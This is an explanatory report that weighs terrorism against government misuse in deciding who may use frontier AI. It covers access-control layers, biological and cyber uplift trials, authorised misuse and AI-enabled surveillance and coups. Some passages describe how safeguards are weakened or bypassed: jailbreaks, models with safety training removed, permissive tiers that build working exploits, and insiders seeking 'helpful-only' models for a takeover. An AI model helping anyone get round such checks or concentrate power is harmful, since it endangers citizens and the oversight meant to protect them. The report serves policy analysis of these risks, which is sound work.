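# Government misuse or terrorism: which risk should weigh more in deciding who may use powerful AI

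## The two risks and the controls that bear on them

AI access control covers the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use an AI model, at what level of capability and for what purposes. It matters most for the strongest general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic build in the United States. These models can write software, read large bodies of text and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and people can use each of these abilities to do harm. Private attackers, especially terrorists, may use a model to do damage they could not do alone. A government may use one against its own citizens. Guarding against one risk can worsen the other, because a rule that denies a capability to private users often leaves it with the state or lets the state decide who else may have it.

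If a model can find flaws in software, an extremist group could use those flaws to shut down a hospital's computers or a water plant, and an interior ministry could use the same flaws to get into the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Both would give the model much the same task, which is to find a way into a system without the owner's permission.

A model that can read millions of messages has the same double use. A blackmailer could search a stolen mail archive for secrets, and a ministry that already has access to the telephone network could search it for everyone who has complained about the president. Before they had the model, the blackmailer had no staff and little skill, while the ministry had police, prisons and the legal power to demand data, and lacked only enough people to read it all.

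### Defining the two risks

Non-state misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by individuals or groups outside government. It excludes accidents, such as a student's experiment that escapes onto a network. It includes fraud and extortion, but the most important case here is terrorism, which is violence against civilians, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological end. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes, names cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm as two scenarios that people often consider under catastrophic misuse. It treats concentration of power as a separate family of scenarios, although the families can overlap.

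Government misuse occurs when people who hold state power use AI to repress, surveil, manipulate or kill anyone living under the state's authority, including foreign residents, or to escape legal limits on their own power. Escaping legal limits counts even when there is no immediate victim, as when a president replaces officials who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that would carry it out.

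Surveillance counts as misuse here when it targets people for lawful opposition or has no outside check. A wiretap under a warrant that an independent court could have refused does not count, since every state watches some people and some of that surveillance prevents murders. A state's own laws alone cannot determine what counts as misuse, because a government that controls parliament can legalise whatever it wants to do.

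A related term, power concentration, means a shift of capability to a few people or institutions that others can no longer check. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines the extreme form as one in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo. Government misuse includes much smaller abuses, such as a police force using AI to track a single union organiser. Power concentration is broader in one respect, because the few people may run a company rather than a government.

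Four neighbouring problems fall outside both definitions:

- Foreign espionage, in which a state uses AI to steal another state's secrets.
- War between states. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* likewise puts war and totalitarian rule in separate categories. Its concerns about war include new weapons and decisions made too fast for anyone to stop an escalation.
- Corporate abuse, from a firm that cheats its customers to a chief executive who uses the firm's own AI to seize power. The executive's conduct becomes government misuse once he holds state power.
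- AI that acts against the people using it, where no human intends the harm.

The last of these borders is not entirely firm. In his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo compared a person who feeds a model an input that makes it misbehave with an AI that does the same to another AI. He argued that these are technically, in some sense, the same problem. For governance, he emphasized the actor, because misuse differs radically depending on who commits it. That supports defining the two risks by who holds the power, as this report does, rather than by the weapon or model involved.

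### Hard cases

Some actors are part state and part private group. A militia might govern a valley, for example, collecting taxes and running courts and a prison. If it uses a model to identify dissenters in the valley, the people there face what the subjects of a police state face, and the act counts as government misuse. If it uses the model to plan a bombing in the distant capital, the act is terrorism. A company that sells access to the model does not need to distinguish between the two, because the militia is a private applicant with no government contract and is subject to the checks meant to stop terrorists in both cases.

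When a state sponsors terrorists abroad, private attackers carry out the violence, so the harm counts as non-state misuse. But the sponsor can give them genuine identity papers and a respectable front company, so they will probably pass checks designed to catch private attackers. When a government hires such a group to attack its own opposition, the harm counts as government misuse.

Officials can also act alone. A police officer who uses the department's model to follow a former partner is committing government misuse, even if every superior would condemn it, because the access came with the job. If the same officer plans an attack from a private account at home, the officer is a private attacker. The hardest case to classify is a scientist in a state laboratory who uses official access to make a pathogen for a cause of their own. It makes sense to count that harm as terrorism, since the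 aim and the victims are those of terrorism. But the access came from the state, so a control designed only to catch suspicious outsiders would miss it.

### The layers of access control

A developer can restrict a model at seven points, from the decision to publish it to the decision to cut off a customer.

| Layer | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | The developer, unless a government forbids release | Everyone outside the developer while the files stay private; nobody once they are public |
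| Identity checks | The developer, usually relying on documents that a state issues | Anyone who wants an account at that level |
| Trusted access | The developer, and in some cases in 2026 the US government | Everyone outside the approved group |
| Usage policy | The developer; some government customers negotiate their own terms | Every user, except where a contract changes the terms |
| Refusals and output filters | The developer, through training and separate software | Every user of that version of the model |
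| Logging | The developer, sometimes by agreement with the customer | Users whose requests the developer or customer stores |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer, or a government by order | The account holder |

**Release of weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. The later layers therefore depend heavily on this one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety plans, quotes one developer's promise to restrict a frontier-level model's weights to essential staff at first. The developer also planned to limit retraining by customers, because retraining can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often. The graders gave the plan zero for proof that its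 containment measures would be enough.

**Identity checks** range from none to passport inspection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as a model's capability and potential for harm grow. People could use deliberately limited teaching models anonymously, users of research models would have to register and identify themselves, and only vetted organisations with vetted purposes could use frontier models. The proposal also warns against locking down weak systems out of worry about strong ones.

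Part of this scale already exists. OpenAI's programme for security researchers asks individuals to provide a government identity document and complete a "know your customer" check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, turns away applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. OpenAI decides who gets access, but people whose governments withhold identity papers may be unable to pass the check.

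Under a **trusted-access** scheme, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while OpenAI opened access to a wider group through several levels of verification.

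OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how vetting changes what a model will do. When a user with an ordinary account requested a working attack on a published flaw in a common web framework, the model warned or refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, it wrote the attack code and instructions. When asked to test the attack against a live internet address, the verified defender's version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built the tool and used it to break into a test server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model, so the smaller group mostly gained fewer refusals.

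By November 2026 both companies routinely used such tiers. OpenAI had a "Blue" and a "Red" level, and even Red organisations needed separate approval to use its GPT-6 Cyber model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models under extra safeguards, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and Claude Mythos 5.2 open only to approved partners.

The developer does not always choose the partners. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. The government then let one return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure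 providers. The Information's September article *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a White House "trusted partner" programme that let companies use the most advanced models before the public could.

A **usage policy** is a developer's contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. According to ConductAtlas, the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use the company's Claude models through another firm's product. It addresses both risks. Users may not facilitate terrorism or give material support to terrorists, and they may not track people without consent, run predictive policing or pick out content for a government to censor.

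Anthropic may make an exception for certain government customers and agree different restrictions, fitted to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and safeguards deal adequately with the potential harms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, in a version from December 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and kept the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and weapons design. At that time the exception applied only to models at a specified level of Anthropic's own risk scale. The company's criteria included the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight over it. These criteria are sensible for telling a constrained agency from an unconstrained one, but Anthropic makes the judgement, and the party it judges is also a customer and possibly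 a regulator.

**Refusals and output filters.** Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A filter is separate software that blocks, slows or reroutes a request, or stops an answer before it reaches the user. Both work without identifying the user, so they are useful against an attacker with a clean record. Users try to get round them with jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its rules. Engineers call a model's resistance to such inputs adversarial robustness. The developer can still give a favoured customer a version with fewer refusals, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

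**Logging.** Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore stores prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content. The company has offered eligible business customers a temporary exemption from storage, and is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data on cloud infrastructure they control. If the customer is a ministry and only the ministry can open the log, outsiders cannot use it to detect the ministry's own misuse.

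**Withdrawal of access.** Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or close the account. At OpenAI, a researcher who lets the required security settings lapse can lose trusted status but keep an ordinary account. OpenAI apologised after a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from individual researchers, who then had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. A company can cut off a private user quickly, but before cutting off its own government it has to consider how that government could retaliate.

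### Authorised misuse

In late 2024, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Buck's Shortform*, his page of brief notes, that "misuse" covers two threats that call for different remedies.

One risk is that weak actors gain destructive power. Shlegeris's standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon it currently lacks the skill to design. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, seriously tried to make such weapons and failed. The danger depends on the technology being offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is much easier than defending. If AI strengthened defenders as much as attackers, wide access would be a far smaller problem.

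The other risk is that people who are already powerful gain much more control over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to carry out a self-coup, seizing powers that the law denies to the office, and then keep them through surveillance on a scale no regime can manage today. Shlegeris also included the chief executive of an AI company who becomes a dictator, so the category is wider than government misuse.

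The two risks call for different controls because the potential misusers have different degrees of control over the model. A developer can hinder a terrorist who is an ordinary customer by training the model to refuse help with weapons or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Shlegeris did not think such measures would help when the head of the company wants the harmful task done or when the government takes over the system. For those cases he suggested transparency, which would make it harder for a small group to conspire in secret, and security against thieves and insiders. He complained that much work on misuse addresses terrorism but is described as if it addressed both threats.

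In *All of jbash's Comments + Replies*, the commenter jbash pointed out a gap in the security section of Shlegeris's note. jbash wrote that theft of the model by a powerful third party was not the main danger, because such parties "will be fully authorized to misuse them". Shlegeris agreed and added the remark to his note. Authorised misuse is harmful use by someone whom the access rules permit to use the system. For example, a ministry with a valid contract passes the identity check and holds trusted access. Security controls cannot prevent this misuse because they only separate permitted users from others. jbash also claimed that authorised misuse is by far the most important risk, which depends on its likelihood and scale, but offered no evidence for this.

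Fabien Roger replied in the same thread that robust refusals can hinder an insider. Suppose a chief executive wants a model's help with a takeover. If the ordinary version's training is robust, it will probably refuse anything egregious, so the executive needs a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. The company can require other people to be involved in any use of that version. If instead any employee could talk the ordinary model into anything, the company would have to guard every use of it, which would cripple productivity. On this account, refusals do not stop the insider by themselves, but they force the request through procedures where a colleague may see it and object.

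Roger's argument applies only partly to governments. It works where someone outside the ruler's circle controls access, such as a company that must agree before an agency receives a more permissive model, but not where the state runs its own helpful-only model. Roger also conceded that much of the risk comes from powerful people doing the ordinary things powerful people do, such as increasing surveillance of dissidents, and he thought both refusals and insider security were nearly useless against that. The ministry reading messages is an example. Marketing departments also sort a million texts by topic and attitude, so a model that sees only the texts has little reason to refuse.

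### Three senses of "weigh more"

People who ask whether terrorism or government misuse should weigh more may be asking any of three things.

They may mean expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of event multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over some period. This depends partly on facts about what AI adds to each actor's abilities and how often each has killed in the past. It also depends on how one weighs the loss of political freedom against the loss of life.

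Saying that one risk should weigh more can also mean that it has the stronger moral claim, even when the harms are equal. If police kill ten people and terrorists kill ten, some would say the state has done the graver wrong because it had undertaken to protect the people it killed. Others would answer that the state's first duty to citizens is to protect them from murder, whoever the murderer is. Companies face a similar question. A developer deceived by a terrorist is in a different moral position from one that knowingly signed a contract with a secret police force.

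The remaining sense concerns the design of a particular control, where the total harm expected from each risk matters less than how much the control would change it. Suppose, with invented figures, that expected harm is 10 units from non-state misuse and 100 from government misuse. Training a model to refuse help with pathogens might cut the first by a fifth and raise the second by a thousandth. That removes 2 units of harm and adds 0.1, so the control is worth having even though government misuse is the larger risk. A compulsory register of AI users that the interior ministry can search might cut the first by a twentieth and raise the second by a fiftieth. That removes 0.5 units and adds 2, so the register is not worth having. If the two totals were swapped, the register would remove 5 units and add 0.2, and it would be worth having.

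The following sections treat these senses separately, because an answer in one does not settle the others. Someone can believe that governments are the greater danger and still want the rules on pathogen design to be based on the risk of terrorism, because a refusal there gives a ministry hardly any new power over its citizens. The same person can consistently oppose the searchable register.

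## What AI adds to the capacity of terrorists

The deaths to expect from mass-casualty terrorism in a year are the product of four quantities:

*expected deaths = number of people who want mass casualties × share of them who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths when one succeeds*

AI could affect how many people want to kill, how many of them try, how likely they are to succeed and how many people die. A chatbot might feed a lonely person's grievances until they want to kill, a weapon that looks easier to make might tempt more people to try, and a model that could design new pathogens might make attacks deadlier. Most research concerns the chance of success, because researchers can test it. They give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The difference between the groups is called the uplift.

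AI's help to terrorists matters only if somebody would use it, because expected deaths depend on the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A model that triples the chance of success triples expected deaths if everything else stays the same, but adds none if nobody attempts an attack.

### Who wants mass casualties

Most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. They usually want a political effect, and an epidemic is hard to start and control. Even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and a group with reliable weapons has little reason to spend scarce money on one that may fail and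 expose its members.

Cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake are the exception, because they have no supporters to lose. The FBI has recently publicised a category of "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want to bring about its collapse.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known case of a group with both the wish and the means to attempt a biological attack. It had money, scientists and engineers. CSIS credits it with limited success in weaponising biological agents, but it never managed to kill with them. A capable model might have improved its chances. But the cult was able to make a chemical weapon instead, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more.

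### Tests and trials on a screen

Early studies found that AI gave little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. The research institute RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without a model from the summer of 2023, and experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

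Models have since become much better at the relevant science. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, many about why an experiment has gone wrong. Test-takers have to pick every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. In the original study, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. In April 2026, SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, gave it to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken it.

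A model's high test score does not establish that a novice can use the model effectively. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

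The study was small, with ten people without scientific backgrounds doing the written tests and 47 with technical training doing the coding tasks, typically one each. AI also gave no advantage on a long virology design exercise, perhaps because the researchers had given every participant the key paper. If so, AI helped on other tasks partly by finding the right literature quickly. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them.

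### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether any of this carries over to physical work, a randomised trial held from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or technical instruction. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

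The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

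So few people finished the core tasks that the trial is weak evidence against uplift. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but the effect could still be large enough to concern a security service.

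Unlike terrorists, participants did not have to buy materials or set up equipment in secret, which made their work easier. But they had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters and described it in technical terms. A novice looking at a flask of dying cells may not know what to ask, or whether the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. People with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

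Some of the skill is manual and visual. The AI group and the internet group both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

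Small errors also compound over long procedures. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and so completes the whole procedure about 11% of the time. If AI raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the completion rate rises to about 35%. A model can therefore look impressive on single steps while most attempts at the whole procedure still fail, and a modest further improvement on each step could more than triple the completion rate.

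The gap may narrow. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate how much of a barrier hands-on knowledge is. They also report three laboratory experiments in which a robot followed a model's instructions and assembled DNA correctly. A novice with such a robot needs less manual skill. The models in the 2025 trial are also now well over a year old.

### Developers' own studies

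By July 2025, only one of seven major developers had run a human trial of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model whose safeguards the company had removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's mid-2025 measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The company applied stronger safeguards to its models as a result. This estimate does not contradict the laboratory trial, because a written plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon.

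Later trials used people with more training. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had given biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, 16 hours to write a protocol for making a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for users of the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set fewer than 1.8 as the threshold for a notable result. No participant produced a complete protocol, but experts in the same round of testing could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios.

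By June, Anthropic thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, one reason skilled people benefit more is that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. But expertise is becoming less of an advantage in some work. In a defensive exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell general biologists' plans from plant specialists' when both groups had help from the model and an AI expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol also meaningfully helped experts, though they still had to supply judgement.

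Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to stay limited by their own skills, while organised groups can pool expertise and equipment, and insiders can bypass checks. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, had the credentials that reviewers in a trusted-access scheme look for. Vetting may therefore admit the rare expert who would gain a lot from the model, even if it keeps out many people who would gain little.

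Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered more kinds of weapon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, some with a pre-release model and some without, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an existing plan. The percentages below are the experts' estimates for plans made with the model's help.

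| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% | Not assessed |

Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested. The percentages are expert opinion, since nobody carried out any of the plans. Still, biology gets the most attention but showed the least uplift, which is a reason not to treat all these weapons as one problem.

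Results also depend on the baseline. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The difference was not statistically significant. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release adds danger. But if every developer makes it, each release can seem to add little danger while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

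Outsiders have few ways to check the developers' work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment.

### What terrorists have done with AI

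Terrorists' documented uses of AI are much more ordinary. According to CSIS, the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centred on Afghanistan, has reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. The branch produced fake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. Two months later, after an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, a video showed a synthetic presenter reading the news. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on AI propaganda and a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots.

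AI tools could increase the number of people who want to kill, though it is unclear by how much. A chatbot can act as a patient recruiter who is always available. But most propaganda fails, most isolated people never become terrorists, and making propaganda cheaper to produce does not make it more convincing.

There is also some evidence that terrorists have used AI in planning. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. The main accused, whom investigators linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Even if the accusation is true, he might have learned enough from YouTube alone.

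Controls on frontier models would do little about most of this. On 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download, and many of them can write a leaflet. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects weaker open models to be good enough for small attack drones too, because terrorists accept less accurate targeting than armies do. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells safety tools to AI developers. The case for restricting frontier models is strongest for tasks that weaker models cannot do, such as the harder parts of biology and finding new flaws in software.

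### Cyberattack and biology

AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. Amodei still worries more about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and he sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest enough.

A software company can correct a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, although some will be slow to install it. A pathogen spreads by itself while health services are still trying to detect it, and they then have to vaccinate and treat people one at a time. An attack on a hospital's computers could kill patients, but the harm would not spread from them to their families.

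A developer can also treat cyber and biology differently within one product. Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be its most capable model yet at cyber tasks, so the public version, Fable 5, has filters that pass such requests to an older model. AI probably raises the frequency of cyberattacks more than their lethality. No AI-aided biological attack has succeeded so far, and the concern is how many people a single success would kill.

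### The rare motive and the willingness gap

Amodei argues that the world has been safe partly because the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it are seldom found in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined, with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. AI could give him that skill, and the rarity of murderous experts would then no longer protect people. Amodei writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", even if it is extremely rare.

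How worrying this is depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause mass casualties and can use a capable model without safeguards, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. The chance of at least one success would be about 10% a year and 39% over five years. With ten such people, the five-year chance would be about 0.5%. Amodei says only that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious people who would gain from AI. His argument also requires that someone with a motive begin, persist for months and succeed.

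He acknowledges this in what he considers the best objection to his view, that bad actors may not use the help even when it works. Biological weapons may infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and do not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. A process that takes months may also need more patience than most disturbed people have. The laboratory trial hints at this, since 25 of its 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, even though they were earning an hourly wage and risking nothing.

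Amodei calls this gap between ability and willingness "very flimsy protection". He argues that loners' motives can change for any reason and that ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, have shown great patience. This answers the point about patience but not the one about aims, because most organised groups have supporters and political goals that an epidemic would damage. The most dangerous person would have both a nihilist's hatred and a hijacker's discipline, and Aum Shinrikyo showed that a whole group can come close to this combination. The gap therefore lowers the risk, perhaps by a great deal, but a developer cannot count on it. It could also shrink without any change in motives if AI agents and laboratory robots cut months of work to days.

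### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

In early 2026, Amodei wrote that he would bet against biological attacks occurring the instant they became widely possible, but that over a few years he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", with potentially millions of casualties. In March 2026, Fishman predicted that small, targeted attacks using AI would probably happen within the next few years, most likely with drones. Later that year, CSIS expected a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers but no dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. These forecasts are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of attack, but none includes a probability.

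There is reason to be cautious about forecasts of how much AI would help terrorists. Before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The real figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters overestimated both the novices and the help they would get from AI, even though they knew the tasks, the equipment and the deadline. To forecast attacks, they would also have to estimate how many people want to kill on a large scale and how long those people would keep trying, which uplift trials do not measure.

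## What AI adds to a government's power over its citizens

Most governments already have the money, weapons and trained staff that terrorists lack. But a government's power over its own citizens is limited because it needs other people to carry out its orders. Soldiers must be willing to fire on a crowd, clerks must compile lists of names, and informers must report what their neighbours say. Any of them can refuse, warn the people on the lists, give documents to a journalist or change sides. AI could weaken this limit by doing their work.

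### Why rulers need cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators cannot stay in power without soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. These people therefore keep some power, even where the constitution gives all of it to the dictator.

In an August 2025 interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained how this works in an army. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Soldiers who dislike a government will still arrest its opponents if they expect their colleagues to do the same. Once they stop expecting this, the government can fall quickly, even if few soldiers have changed their opinion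 of it.

Civilians can also withhold cooperation. Davidson said that discontent after one military coup in Ghana was so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. A ruler who foresees such trouble may never give the order. Governments have often found enough willing people to carry out massacres, but the need for cooperation makes repression harder to carry out and to hide.

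### Surveillance, step by step

Surveillance consists of collecting information, linking it to particular people, interpreting it and acting on it. AI saves a different amount of labour at each step.

**Collecting** information on citizens needed few people even before AI, since phone networks and street cameras record automatically. The recordings are of little use without the other steps. In *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that having more high-resolution cameras did not by itself reduce unrest.

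**Linking** means attaching a name to a face, a voice or an anonymous account. To identify a protester from a photograph, police once had to find someone who recognised the person. Facial-recognition software compares the photograph with a database and returns the most likely matches. Beraja and colleagues describe a 2018 contract in which a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

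Language models change the **interpreting** step most. Older software could search for forbidden words, but people avoided those words by using slang, jokes and pictures. A language model can detect that a joke about a long-dead emperor is really about the president.

Governments may also lack staff who can read a minority's language and are willing to inform on its speakers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that the Chinese state is paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. Most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, cannot do this well, because companies have little reason to build models for such small markets.

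**Acting** ranges from deleting a post, which software can do within seconds, to making an arrest, which still takes police officers. A large amount of paperwork lies between the two, and Forethought expects AI to matter a good deal there. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A tax office with cheap AI labour could audit every donor to the opposition and find real mistakes in some of their returns, so the only abuse would be in the choice of whom to audit.

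### The labour needed to read a country's messages

To use invented figures, suppose a country has 50 million adults who each send 40 messages a day, or 2 billion in all. If a clerk needs five seconds to read one, reading them all takes about 2.8 million hours a day. If each clerk works eight hours a day for 220 days a year, the government would need about 580,000 clerks, which is more than one in every hundred adults. Paying them $10,000 each would cost $5.8 billion a year. Many of them would also find messages from their own friends and relatives.

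A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each message takes 100 tokens, covering the text, some context and the model's assessment, and a small model costs 10 US cents per million tokens, reading everything costs $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. That is about 1/800 of what the clerks would cost. An interior ministry could still afford it at ten times the price.

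The ministry would want people to check the results. If the model flags one message in 10,000, checkers would have to review 200,000 a day, which would take about 700 staff at a minute per message. If they confirm one in fifty, and two police officers spend half a working day visiting each sender, the visits would take about 6,600 officers.

| Task | Staff without AI | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
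| Reading every message | 580,000 | Almost none |
| Checking flagged messages | Included above | 700 |
| Visiting 4,000 people a day | 6,600 | 6,600 |

Needing fewer people matters more than saving money, because a government can pick 700 checkers for their loyalty and watch them closely, which it could hardly do with 580,000 clerks. Most of the remaining work is visits, so the ministry also has a reason to prefer penalties that software can impose, such as closing an account or refusing to sell someone a train ticket.

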